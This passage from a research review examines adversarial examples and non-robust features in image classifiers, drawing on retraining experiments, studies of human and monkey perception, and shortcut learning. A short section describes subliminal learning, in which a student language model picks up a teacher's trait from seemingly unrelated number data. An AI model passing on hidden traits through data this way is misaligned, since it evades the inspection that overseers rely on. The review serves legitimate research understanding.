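Fixed targets are harder to explain. With two classes, every target is the opposite of the true label, so the terms in the first part no longer cancel and instead consistently favour the wrong answer. Kumano and colleagues addressed this case only by adding the assumption that standard classifiers rely on non-robust features, which is close to what the experiment was supposed to show. Their theory therefore explains this stricter experiment less well than the one more open to Goh's objection.

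The orthogonality assumption also forces the budget to be tiny. It can grow only like $\sqrt{d/N}$, where $d$ is the number of pixel values and $N$ is the number of training images, while budgets in practice grow like $\sqrt d$. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, this makes the budget about 224 times smaller, ignoring constants.

A second paper, *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024), removed this restriction. It allows any distribution of images, any perturbation budget and an ordinary one-step gradient attack, but requires a hidden layer so wide that each unit barely changes during training. The required width grows at least as fast as the square of the number of pixel values, although about 100 units were enough in an experiment with 100-dimensional artificial data. The perturbation is again a weighted sum of the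 training images, plus a remainder that matters less as the dimension grows. The two networks provably agree on images that are far enough from the decision boundary and satisfy a further condition on how consistently they resemble the training images of each class.

Both papers study shallow networks, and the features in their perturbations are the raw training images added together. Deep networks build up more abstract features, which the theory does not describe. The theory also applies when the labels are meaningless. In one test for the first paper, the original images were random noise with random labels. A new network trained on 10,000 other noise images with adversarial perturbations recovered 99% of the original labels. As with Wallace's 32 points, the perturbations contained what the first network had memorised. The theory explains how a perturbation can contain information from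 a training set, but only a test on new photographs can show that the information is useful beyond that set.

### The contrast with subliminal learning

Language models can also pick up information from seemingly unrelated data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the best-known case, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. A "teacher" model instructed to be obsessed with cats continued lists of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers sometimes began to express a love of cats, even though the data contained no mention of cats.

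Cloud and colleagues found this when the two models started from the same parameters, but not when they started from independent random ones. According to *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), their theory is that training on a teacher's outputs moves a student with the same starting parameters in a direction aligned with the teacher. The numbers can then affect the student without containing any pattern that would be useful to another model. This mechanism can't explain the retraining experiment, because the new network starts from its own random parameters and often has a different architecture.

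Later work has made the contrast less sharp. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that, in a test with three animals, no preference passed between the Qwen and OLMo model families. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* found that in base language models, which have not had chat training, the effect does not require a shared starting point, training corpus, size or architecture. The effect in the original finding required a shared starting point, as *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) also describes it, but evidently not every form of subliminal learning does.

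### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

Nakkiran accepted that ordinary PGD finds features and asked whether other attacks could fool a network without adding any. For example, an attack that pushes a dog towards "airplane" may make the image slightly bluer, because airplanes usually appear against blue sky, and that tint would help another network to recognise airplanes.

The method uses ten extra networks, $f_1,\dots,f_{10}$, trained on the same data from different random starts. For an image $x$ with true class $y$ and target $t$, ordinary PGD lowers the loss $L(f,x,t)$ of the network $f$ under attack. Nakkiran's attack lowers

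$$L(f,x,t)+\frac1{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}L(f_i,x,y)$$

instead. The first term pushes $f$ towards the target, and the second keeps the other ten networks on the true class. A change that all eleven networks read as "airplane" lowers the first term but raises the second, so the attack has to look for weaknesses that only $f$ has.

Nakkiran tested whether the resulting images made another ResNet-18, which was not used in the attack, predict the target class. The last two columns of the table show how well a new network classified ordinary photographs after training on a fixed-target set made with each attack.

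| Attack | Fools the attacked network | Fools a new network | True label after retraining | Shifted label after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's attack, ℓ2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |
| PGD, ℓ∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack, ℓ∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

The networks trained on Nakkiran's examples learned the visible rule that dogs are "frogs" and almost nothing else. This also counts against the simplest version of Wallace's explanation, that the new network learns by copying the first network's outputs. The first network gives the target label for about 99% of these images, as it does for the PGD images, so copying should have worked equally well with both sets.

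However, part of the drop may come from the way the attack works. Besides avoiding frog features, the second term in the loss rewards changes that make the other ten networks more confident that the image shows a dog, so it may add faint dog features to an image whose new label is "frog". This would push a new network towards the shifted labels. A random-target set avoids the problem, since any added dog features would be paired with every label about equally often. Crawford and colleagues tried this and got 11.3%, barely more than guessing, compared with 62.0% for ordinary PGD. Their fixed-target figures were 7.8% and 33.4%. The perturbations therefore do seem to contain very little about the target class.

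Nakkiran's results also limit one of the replies from Engstrom and colleagues, who argued that if PGD leaked only a small amount of feature information, the new network would mostly follow the visible rule. The network did not do so in their own fixed-target experiment, but it did in Nakkiran's ℓ∞ experiment with ordinary PGD. Whether a network prefers the faint patterns to the visible ones therefore depends on the attack and the network. At least in these experiments, though, networks learned something from the faint patterns regardless of which attack or network was used.

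### Black and white squares

Nakkiran also showed that adversarial examples can appear when the data have no fragile patterns to learn. The images are the noisy black or white squares from Nakkiran's objection to the definition of a non-robust feature, but one in ten is mislabeled. Average brightness still distinguishes black from white under any attack that changes each pixel by less than 0.9.

Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fit 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. Changing each pixel by 0.01 was then enough to flip the network's prediction for almost every test image. The brightness rule can withstand changes about ninety times larger.

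Around 1,000 training images have the wrong label, and each looks almost exactly like thousands of images with the right one. Two squares of the same colour never differ by more than 0.2 in any pixel, so to fit both labels, the network's output has to change sharply between nearly identical images. A network trained for only one pass through the data learned the simple rule and was robust. The vulnerability appeared with further training, which forced the network to memorise the wrong labels. It requires pixel noise as well as wrong labels, because without pixel noise the network could not tell a mislabelled square from the others of its colour.

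This is much like Tanay and Griffin's explanation, in which overfitting tilts the boundary between classes. Engstrom and colleagues welcomed the example as showing that adversarial examples can come from overfitting. They added that it supports their view that the data matter, because the same kind of network does not become vulnerable on clean squares.

They wrote that their main claim was that fixing the bugs in models would not be enough to get rid of adversarial examples. They had never meant to claim that these examples come only from useful features, or only from the dataset. But the original abstract had said that adversarial examples "can be directly attributed to" non-robust features, which is easy to read as a claim about all adversarial examples. Nakkiran's results do not contradict the narrower claim. If ordinary attacks can use features that help a network classify new photographs,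 removing every bug will still leave it vulnerable.

### How common are adversarial bugs?

Nakkiran had to change the attack to get bugs, so the results don't tell us how many turn up in an ordinary attack. Crawford and colleagues measured this in January 2026. Their test for bugs compares how four separately trained networks respond to the original image $x$ and the altered image $x_{\text{adv}}$. If $\tilde f$ is the average output of the four, the measure is

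$$JS_\Delta=\frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x),\,\tilde f(x_{\text{adv}})\big)}{\rho},$$

where $JS$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The number $\rho$ is the average distance between the outputs for real images of the original class and of the target class. A value near 0 points to a bug, and a value near 1 to a changed feature of the data.

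Crawford and colleagues compared two ResNet-50 models trained on CIFAR-10, one with standard training and one with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which searches for parameters where the loss stays low even if the parameters change slightly. In the table, successful adversarial examples with $JS_\Delta$ below 0.05 count as bugs.

| ℓ∞ budget | Robust accuracy, standard training | Share of bugs, standard training | Robust accuracy, SAM | Share of bugs, SAM |
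|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 51.4% | 79.1% | 9.2% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 32.3% | 7.5% | 8.0% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 10.4% | 0.7% | 1.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.0% |

With standard training, about half of the successful examples at the smallest budget are bugs, but hardly any are at 8/255, the usual budget for CIFAR-10. Crawford and colleagues infer that exploiting a bug often takes a smaller change than altering a feature of the data, and that PGD tends to alter features once the budget is large enough.

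At the smallest budget, the share depends heavily on the cut-off, rising from 23.1% with a cut-off of 0.01 to 64.3% with 0.10. At 8/255, it stays between 0% and 0.2% for all three cut-offs. The share also fell with larger budgets on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, from 22.3% at 3/255 to 0.6% at 8/255. For an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the bugs became rare only at a much larger budget. They made up 26.1% of successful examples at 8/255 and 2.3% at 32/255.

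The measure relies on transfer, so a flaw that all five networks share could be counted as a pattern in the data. A separate test suggests that the measure does distinguish two kinds of example. Crawford and colleagues made ordinary PGD examples and non-transferring ones, both at 16/255, then applied small random crops, rotations, flips and colour changes like those used in training. Real features of an image should survive such small changes. The ordinary examples kept their target label 95.1% of the time, compared with 3.9% for the non-transferring ones, or bugs. For the bugs, the network went back to the correct answer in 85.7% of cases.

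The SAM results are good evidence for the narrower claim by Engstrom and colleagues. SAM removed most of the bugs at small budgets, and the network became somewhat more robust there, but at 8/255 it was still almost completely vulnerable. SAM did not make the features more robust. Crawford and colleagues estimated the smallest ℓ∞ change that alters the features a network has learned. The average was 0.013, or about 3 levels out of 255, for both the standard network and the SAM network. For an adversarially trained network it was 0.051, or about 13 levels.

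### Retesting the robust set

The robust set was the other half of the original case. Ilyas and colleagues had found that standard training on it gives partial robustness at ℓ2 budgets of 0.25 and 0.5. Crawford and colleagues rebuilt the set and tested it with ℓ∞ attacks:

| Training | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, 3/255 | Robust accuracy, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, ordinary photographs | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
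| Standard, control set | 81.5% | 3.4% | 2.0% |
| Standard, robust set | 84.5% | 42.2% | 2.0% |
| Adversarial, ordinary photographs | 87.8% | 83.2% | 61.6% |

Training on the robust set still makes a large difference to robustness at 3/255, but at 8/255 the resulting network is no more robust than the one trained on the control set, whose images keep the features of a standard network. This doesn't contradict the original figures, because 8/255 allows perturbations with an ℓ2 size of about 1.74, over three times the larger budget in the 2019 experiment.

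Only 6.4% of the successful attacks on the robust-set network at 8/255 were bugs by the same measure. Most changed features that the other networks also used. Bugs are therefore unlikely to explain the gap between 2.0% and 61.6%, even if adversarial training protects against them and the robust set does not.

To see what the network had learned, Crawford and colleagues used its features to build another set of images in the same way. If the network relied on robust features, the new images should have looked like their labels, as those in the robust set do. But the non-robust features had returned, so the new images looked more like the starting photographs, as images built from a standard network's features do.

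Crawford and colleagues conclude that the robust set contained non-robust features. They cite evidence that networks can build robust features by combining many non-robust ones. An image rebuilt to match a robust network's features would then contain those non-robust features too, and standard training can use them separately. Li and colleagues took the gap as a sign that robust features are not enough to make a network robust. On Crawford and colleagues' account, the experiment can't show whether they are, because standard training never made the network use only robust features.

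The improvement at 3/255 is still good evidence that changing the training images can make a network more robust. The failure at 8/255 doesn't prove that the vulnerability has a cause outside the data, since the rebuilt images still contained non-robust features. But it does mean nobody has yet used this method to show that standard training produces a robust network once those features are gone.

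## What do non-robust features look like, and can people see them?

The retraining experiments show that networks use non-robust features, but not what those features look like. The definition covers only how a feature behaves within a perturbation budget, not whether people can see it. Researchers have therefore tried to make the features visible and tested whether people respond to them.

### Pictures of features

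Linear features are the easiest to draw. Each one assigns a weight to each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, so the weights form a small colour picture. Goh made such pictures for frogs and trucks, using the main directions in which the images vary. Patterns with fine detail were less useful and less robust than smooth ones.

The fragility of these features follows from the formula for robust usefulness. An ℓ2 attack of size $\varepsilon$ lowers a linear feature's usefulness by $\varepsilon/s$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the images along the feature's direction, taken as a unit vector. When $\varepsilon = 0.5$, a feature with $s = 5$ loses only 0.1, while one with $s = 0.25$ loses 2, more than enough to make its usefulness negative. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar colours, so $s$ is small for a direction that alternates from one pixel to the next.

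A single fine pattern of this kind is too weak to help a classifier much. Goh's "ensembles" add up many such patterns, and Buckner suggests that we might call the sum a texture if we could recognise it. This is a guess based on linear features, but a deep network's feature cannot be shown in a single picture, because its response to one pixel depends on the rest of the image.

Researchers often display the gradient of a deep network's loss with respect to the image as a picture. A standard network's gradient looks like noise. Tsipras and colleagues found that the gradients of adversarially trained networks follow the outlines and other visible parts of the object, and that large attacks on these networks produce pictures resembling the target class. We would expect this if adversarial training makes a network stop using non-robust features. But a gradient mixes the effects of all the features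 a network uses, so the noisy picture from a standard network doesn't show what any single feature responds to.

### Coarse and fine detail

Spatial frequency measures how quickly brightness or colour changes across an image. A sky that slowly darkens towards the top has low frequencies, while fur and small print have high ones. Any image is a sum of waves of different frequencies. Across the 32 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image, the lowest-frequency wave goes from light to dark and back once, and the highest-frequency wave does so sixteen times, switching at every pixel. A low-pass filter removes the high frequencies and leaves a blurred picture, while a high-pass filter removes the low frequencies and leaves faint edges and texture.

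Several findings link non-robust features to high frequencies, but they don't establish that the two are the same. According to the survey *It Is All About Data* (2023), people classify images mostly by their low frequencies, while networks can also use high ones, so an attacker can hide changes there. The survey also reports that universal perturbations, each of which fools a network on many different images, consist mainly of high frequencies. *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) credits Wang and colleagues, among others, with finding in 2020 that networks are more vulnerable to high-frequency changes. Hendrycks and Gilmer showed that a network can learn to classify photographs from high frequencies that people can hardly see.

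This evidence shows that non-robust features can be high-frequency, but not that all of them are. If they all were, attacks on low frequencies should not work so well, and researchers were already designing such attacks in 2018. The survey also describes evidence that adversarial training, and training on images with added random noise, can make networks more vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations.

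Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, called the idea that adversarial examples are high-frequency noise a "common misconception". They found that the frequencies depend on the dataset and differ greatly between networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on images from ImageNet. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) filtered the perturbations by frequency. On CIFAR-10, either the low or the high frequencies alone still did a lot of damage. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, most of the damage came from low frequencies. Perturbations made for a model that relied more on low frequencies were also more concentrated at low frequencies.

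A non-robust feature can be a coarse or a fine pattern, because the definition doesn't specify which. The faint blue tint in Nakkiran's airplane example has the lowest possible frequency if it covers the whole image evenly.

### Briefly shown images

Adversarial perturbations might influence people weakly, even though ordinary experience suggests they have no effect. A photograph of a dog contains so much evidence of a dog that a weak influence might never change anyone's answer. Researchers therefore designed experiments in which the visible content has less effect on people's answers.

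In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed 38 participants adversarial images for only 63 or 71 milliseconds and asked them to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. To make the perturbations, they attacked ten networks at once, after adding a first layer to each that blurs the image much as the eye does away from the centre of gaze. They allowed each pixel value to change by up to 32 levels out of 255, four times the usual CIFAR-10 limit and enough to be noticeable on the screen.

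As a control, the researchers turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to the photograph. Flipping keeps the perturbation's strength and graininess but breaks its alignment with the image. Two networks that had not been used to create the perturbations changed their answers for fewer than 1.5% of the control images, while the real attacks succeeded 57% to 89% of the time.

People made more mistakes when the perturbation was the right way up. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports a difference of 4 to 9 percentage points, from an experiment with the same design and numbers of participants, and apparently the same data.

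Elsayed and colleagues tested whether the perturbation had only made the images harder to recognise. For example, they perturbed a picture of an airplane towards "dog" or "cat" and made people choose between those two answers. Both answers were wrong, so poor image quality could not favour either of them. People still chose the attacker's target more often than chance for all three pairs of classes.

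However, the perturbations were large enough to hide details that people need to identify an image. In a later version of the cat-and-dog test with no time limit, people misclassified 13.5% of the attacked images and 8.9% of the controls, so Veerabadran and colleagues accepted that hidden details could have caused some of the original effect. Elsayed and colleagues also noticed that the attacks often made visible changes, such as breaking up or strengthening the edges of objects and altering their texture. The study is good evidence that people and networks share some features, but weaker evidence about features too faint to notice.

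### Guessing the machine's label

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) asked people to "think like a machine" and guess which label a network had given an image. Most of their eight experiments used "fooling images", which are abstract patterns or coloured static that a network confidently labels as an object. Unlike adversarial examples in the usual sense, these images were not made by slightly altering a photograph. In the first experiment, 98% of participants chose the network's label over a random one more often than chance. When participants had 48 labels to choose from, 88% still chose the network's label more often than chance.

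Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that these percentages count people, not correct answers. With 48 images and 48 labels, someone who matched the network on only two images counted as agreeing with it, as did half of those who matched it on one. They calculated that 45% of blindfolded participants would have "agreed" by this measure. Their reanalysis of the same data gives the average share of images on which people matched the network:

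| What people saw | Choice of answers | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract patterns | Network's label or a random one | 74.2% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns | Network's first or second choice | 61.6% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns | 48 labels | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Coloured static | 8 images | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits | 9 digits | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a small altered patch | Network's label or a random one | 73.5% | 50% |
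| Objects with an altered surface | Network's label or a random one | 59.6% | 50% |

The agreement is well above chance in most rows, but people may have picked the network's label by ruling out the others. One pattern, which a network labelled "volcano", contains a bright orange curve. When Dujmović and colleagues offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" as the alternatives, the orange curve no longer singled out "volcano". Across ten such images, people agreed with the network 28.5% of the time when the alternatives were chosen this way and 49.8% when they were random. Guessing would give 25%. On new static-like images that the researchers made to fool two ImageNet networks, people did no better than chance.

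Images that fool several networks at once should be the most likely to contain features that any visual system would learn. Dujmović and colleagues therefore tested people on images to which at least nine of ten networks gave the same label. When the alternative labels were well chosen, people picked the networks' label slightly less often than chance.

The last three rows are closest to ordinary adversarial examples because those images started as recognisable pictures. The result for digits is only about five points above chance. The result for patches is higher, but the patches are easy to see and sometimes look like tiny pictures of the target class. Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone could see the gibbon in Goodfellow and colleagues' panda, even when forced to choose.

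They argued that such failures may reflect the limits of people's eyes or of the computer screen, rather than how people recognise objects. Dujmović and colleagues replied that the same method produced some images that people could decipher and others that they couldn't, and that poor eyesight is unlikely to explain the difference. Some attacks also fool networks by changing an object's colour or pose, which people see clearly but ignore. For the faintest perturbations, it is still hard to tell whether people can't see a feature or just don't use it. Some of the signal does seem to reach the brain. Veerabadran and colleagues cite brain scans by Han and colleagues in which early visual cortex responded differently to adversarial perturbations and to random noise.

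### Which omelette looks more like a cat?

Veerabadran and colleagues then tested much smaller perturbations, without a time limit. In one experiment, people saw two versions of the same photograph, such as a picture of an omelette, after an attack had pushed one version towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". They judged which version looked more like a cat in some blocks of trials, and which looked more like a truck in others. The omelette itself can't favour either version, and someone who always picked the more distorted one would give the same answer to both questions.

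The 389 participants chose the networks' answer 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance, averaged over budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels. The effect grew with the budget but was present even at 2 levels, where people chose the networks' answer 52% of the time. A network that wasn't used to make the perturbations gave that answer 85.3% of the time. Two further experiments, each with almost 400 people, found similar biases. In one, the alternative was the same perturbation flipped left to right.

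An effect of two extra choices in a hundred is too small for anyone to notice in themselves, but it is too consistent across hundreds of people to be due to chance. The images that biased people most also tended to bias the separate network most, although the correlations were weak, between 0.13 and 0.29.

In a later experiment, people preferred perturbations made with a self-attention network to those made with a convolutional network. A self-attention network compares distant parts of an image directly, while a convolutional network builds its answer from small neighbourhoods of pixels. The self-attention perturbations followed the edges of objects more closely, and people were somewhat more likely to choose the image with the stronger edges. Veerabadran and colleagues concluded that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical patterns in natural images.

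The experiments show that the perturbations mean something to people, but not that these patterns are non-robust features. An attack of 2 levels can also strengthen an edge very slightly, and edges can be robust features. People might therefore be responding to tiny changes in features they already use. Goh found the same ambiguity in the random-target set.

### People and robust networks

If standard networks rely on features that people don't use, attacks on networks that don't use those features should work better on people. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, attacked a standard ResNet-50 and several adversarially trained ones, then showed the images to online participants for 200 milliseconds. The largest ℓ2 budget in their main tests was 30, which would change each color value by about 20 on the 0–255 scale if the attack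 spread the change evenly.

At this size, perturbations made for the standard network hardly affected people's answers, but perturbations made for a network adversarially trained with a perturbation budget of 3 changed about 90% of their answers. When the attack aimed for a particular class, people chose that class 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by guessing. Blending in a real photograph of the target class to the same extent had almost no effect, so the size of the change can't explain the result. Viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference.

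Small, well-chosen changes to an image can therefore affect people too. A person labeling images "dog" or "cat" acts as a function from images to labels, and that function can be non-robust by the formal definition at a budget of 30. Networks with standard training differ from people in having features that fail at much smaller budgets and that people barely respond to.

However, adversarial training does not make a network classify images as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust ImageNet networks confidently disagreed. One network might answer "lion" and the other "race car". Sixty people chose between the two labels. Their answers matched those of each of the four networks 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, and matched the majority vote of the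 other participants 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

The four networks' scores had to average 50%, because every answer agrees with exactly one of the two networks that a picture was made for. That average is therefore not evidence that the networks match people poorly, but the scores do show that none of the four was reliably closer to people than the rest. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. They matched an individual's answers 67.3% of the time on average, while people matched one another 81.3% of the time. Among these 17, the more robust networks were no closer to people.

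The pictures in this study were far from the network's training images, not slightly altered photographs, and adversarial training does not directly constrain a network's answers that far away. A network can therefore ignore features that are non-robust within its perturbation budget and still rely on robust features that people don't use.

### Monkeys' neurons

People's choices don't show what happens inside the visual system. In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (2022), Guo, Lee and colleagues recorded from 21 sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the brain pathway that recognises objects. They couldn't compute gradients through a brain, so they trained a network to predict the recordings and attacked that network instead. They showed the resulting images to the monkey, used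 the new recordings to improve the network, and repeated this over six days.

For perturbations of the same size, units near the output of a standard ResNet-50 were about ten times as sensitive as the monkey's neurons, relative to their normal variation. Units in adversarially trained networks were slightly less sensitive than the neurons. The attack relied on an imperfect model of the brain, so the neurons' true sensitivity could be higher than measured. On average, an ℓ2 change of about 4 was enough to make a recording site respond as strongly to a picture from its least preferred category as to one from its favourite.

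In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) used similar methods in three monkeys to control activity at chosen recording sites while disturbing the others as little as possible. At three example sites, nearly imperceptible changes to the images raised activity by an average of 3.5 to 5.4 standard deviations, beyond the range that ordinary photographs produced. Activity at the other sites changed much less.

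Neither result shows that a monkey saw the wrong object. The brain could combine signals from many neurons to recognise something, so an attack on a few of them might not change what the monkey recognises. Veerabadran and colleagues describe an earlier study by Yuan and colleagues that did test behaviour. Both monkeys and people responded as predicted to images altered using a model of face-selective neurons, but the alterations were easy to see. So far, the monkey experiments show that tiny image changes can affect biological neurons as well as artificial networks, but they don't show that animals use non-robust features to recognise things.

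### Real patterns or artefacts?

Buckner asks whether non-robust features are real patterns that people miss, or artefacts of the way networks process images. Unlike noise, artefacts can be useful for prediction. A lens flare in a photograph shows where the light is coming from, even though the lens and the light produce the flare together and no such shape exists in the scene. Similarly, when engineers approximate a sudden jump in a signal with a limited number of smooth waves, the approximation overshoots next to the jump. The overshoot reliably marks where the jump is, but gives the wrong value for the signal there.

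The retraining experiment rules out random noise as the whole explanation, but it doesn't rule out artefacts. Still, a feature isn't an artefact just because people can't recognise it. Many birds, for instance, have an extra type of colour receptor and can see strong contrasts in plumage that looks plain and dark to us.

Buckner proposes looking for the cause of each type of feature. Early image generators often produced faint checkerboard patterns, which researchers traced to the spacing of certain operations inside the network and then learned to reduce. If a non-robust feature appeared or disappeared when a design choice like this changed, it would probably be an artefact of that choice.

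Another test is whether very different methods find the same feature. Ilyas and colleagues trained networks with five architectures on a ResNet-50's adversarial examples, and all five learned something useful, which is some evidence of this kind. But all five are convolutional networks that learned by gradient descent from versions of the same photographs, so they could share an artefact. People are a much more independent check. The small biases that Veerabadran and colleagues found in people's choices are evidence that at least part of what an attack adds also affects humans, though that part may consist of robust features.

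The last test is whether changing the feature changes what it is supposed to indicate. Buckner used to get visual migraines when cycling through a particular German forest, where sunlight flickered through the trees. The jagged shapes in the migraines were a perfect sign of being in that forest, but treating the migraines would not have changed the forest. This test is difficult to apply to photographs. Adding a faint cat pattern to a picture doesn't create a cat, but painting on whiskers, which are a real feature of cats, doesn't create one either. The test should work better in a science such as protein folding, where researchers could try to change the pattern in the molecule itself and see whether it folds differently.

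Even with all three tests, whether a feature counts as an artefact can depend on what it is used for. Buckner points out that lens flares are not artefacts when a film director adds them on purpose. Similarly, a faint pattern may be a good clue to the labels in CIFAR-10 but a poor one for identifying cats in photographs from other sources.

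## Are non-robust features shortcuts?

A shortcut is a decision rule that works on the usual test data but fails when conditions change. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The network had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token in the scan. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals, so knowing the hospital was enough to predict it reasonably well.

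Unlike an overfitted rule, a shortcut works on new data from the same source as the training data and fails only when the source or the conditions change. CIFAR-10's test images come from the same source as its training images, so good accuracy on them doesn't show whether the network learned a shortcut or the rule people want it to learn.

Geirhos and colleagues treat an adversarial attack as the worst change of conditions for a particular model, and they regard adversarial examples as at least partly a result of shortcut learning. But if attacks count as changes of conditions, every non-robust feature is a shortcut by definition, because an attack can always destroy or reverse its link to the label. Calling these features shortcuts is informative only if they also fail under changes not designed to fool the network, such as blur, a different hospital or a different task.

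### Photographs that look grey

In the 2019 Distill discussion, Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer argued that Ilyas and colleagues' result was a special case of a principle that researchers who study distribution shift already accepted. In their view, models fail under new conditions because they rely on superficial correlations, and an adversarial attack finds the worst of those conditions.

Without using an attack, they filtered ImageNet photographs to keep only the finest detail, which left images that look plain grey to a person, and then trained and tested a network on them. The network reached 50% accuracy on 1,000 categories, where guessing would get 0.1%. The experiment also avoids Wallace's objection that a retrained network copies an earlier one, because the images kept their true labels and no earlier network had altered them.

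But the training and test images went through the same filter, so the experiment doesn't show that these fine patterns fail when conditions change. They also tested changed conditions and found that adversarial training helped a network withstand changes in fine detail but lowered its accuracy on images with artificial fog, a coarse change, from 85.7% to 55.3%. Hendrycks and Gilmer concluded that adversarially trained networks also rely on superficial patterns, but different ones.

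*Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability* (Benz, Zhang and Kweon, 2021) describes a similar split, in which added noise mainly damages non-robust features, while fog and changes in contrast mainly damage robust ones. A researcher could therefore make either kind of feature look like a shortcut by choosing the right corruption.

Engstrom and colleagues agreed with much of the comment. They welcomed the grey images as another case of learning from data that looks meaningless, and accepted that small perturbations are only a fraction of what a network should withstand. But they disagreed that the point was already familiar. They replied that most researchers had blamed sensitivity to noise on defects in the models, such as boundaries that pass too close to the data, and had expected better models to be free of it. Most of the explanations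 current in 2018 support this reply.

### Texture, a shortcut that people can see

Geirhos had earlier tested networks and people on images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Networks mostly classified the images by texture, while people mostly used shape. If networks rely on texture, then texture is a different kind of shortcut from a non-robust feature, because anyone can see an elephant's wrinkles and a change of a few grey levels won't remove them.

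Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the finding in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that the texture in these images often covered the background as well as the object, which gave texture an advantage, and that it included colours and bits of outline. The human participants also answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have biased them towards shape.

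Burgert and colleagues ran a test that weakens one kind of image information at a time. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its original accuracy after a filter smoothed away texture. It kept only 28% after the researchers cut each image into 36 squares and shuffled them, which breaks up local shapes such as an ear or a wheel. Twenty people who took the same test kept 98% of their accuracy after the smoothing and 76% after the shuffling. The researchers conclude that standard networks depend mainly on local shape.

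The comparison isn't quite even, because by their own measurements a nearly identical filter left about half of the texture, while the shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape. They acknowledge that neither method removes its target completely and that shuffling adds artificial edges. There is stronger evidence that reliance on local shape depends on training, because a ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe kept 62% of its accuracy on the shuffled images.

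In satellite photographs, smoothing away texture hurt accuracy much more. Fields and residential areas differ largely in texture, so using it to classify them is a proper solution, even though the same feature can be a shortcut in another task.

### Other ways of training

Li and colleagues tested features on other tasks because a feature can predict labels without capturing anything real about images. Their example is a backdoor, a mark that someone adds to every training image with a certain label. The mark predicts the label perfectly but has nothing to do with the objects in the images.

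They rebuilt training images to match the features of either a standard or an adversarially trained network, much as Ilyas and colleagues had done for the robust set. They then trained new networks on each set in four ways:

- Supervised learning, which uses the labels.
- Contrastive learning, where the network learns to give similar outputs for two altered versions of one image.
- Masked image modelling, where it fills in hidden parts of an image.
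- Diffusion, where it learns to remove added noise.

To score each network, they fitted a linear classifier to what it had learned and tested it on ordinary photographs.

With supervised learning on Tiny ImageNet, the non-robust set gave 64.5% of the accuracy of ordinary training images, and the robust set gave 88.0%. With diffusion, the figures were 14.1% and 86.1% respectively. Li and colleagues call non-robust features "paradigm-wise shortcuts", meaning that they help only under the kind of training that produced them.

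Non-robust features extracted from networks trained without supervision also work best with the training method they came from. When the team extracted them from contrastive networks on CIFAR-10, a new contrastive network trained on them reached 60.0% accuracy, while a supervised one reached only 18.7%. Features from a diffusion model gave 31.1% accuracy with diffusion training and at most 18.1% with the other methods.

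One difference between the two sets makes the result hard to interpret. The team let the robust images change without limit, so they could come to look like their labels, but limited the non-robust images to an ℓ2 change of 0.5. Most of what a person sees in a non-robust image therefore comes from the different photograph or random noise it started from. A network that learns to fill in hidden parts mainly has to reproduce this visible content, and keeping a faint pattern would barely help it do so. It would score badly even if the pattern were a real regularity in photographs of cats.

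The backdoor comparison is also imperfect. A backdoor predicts the label only because someone put it there, and it does not help to classify clean test images, whereas non-robust features do.

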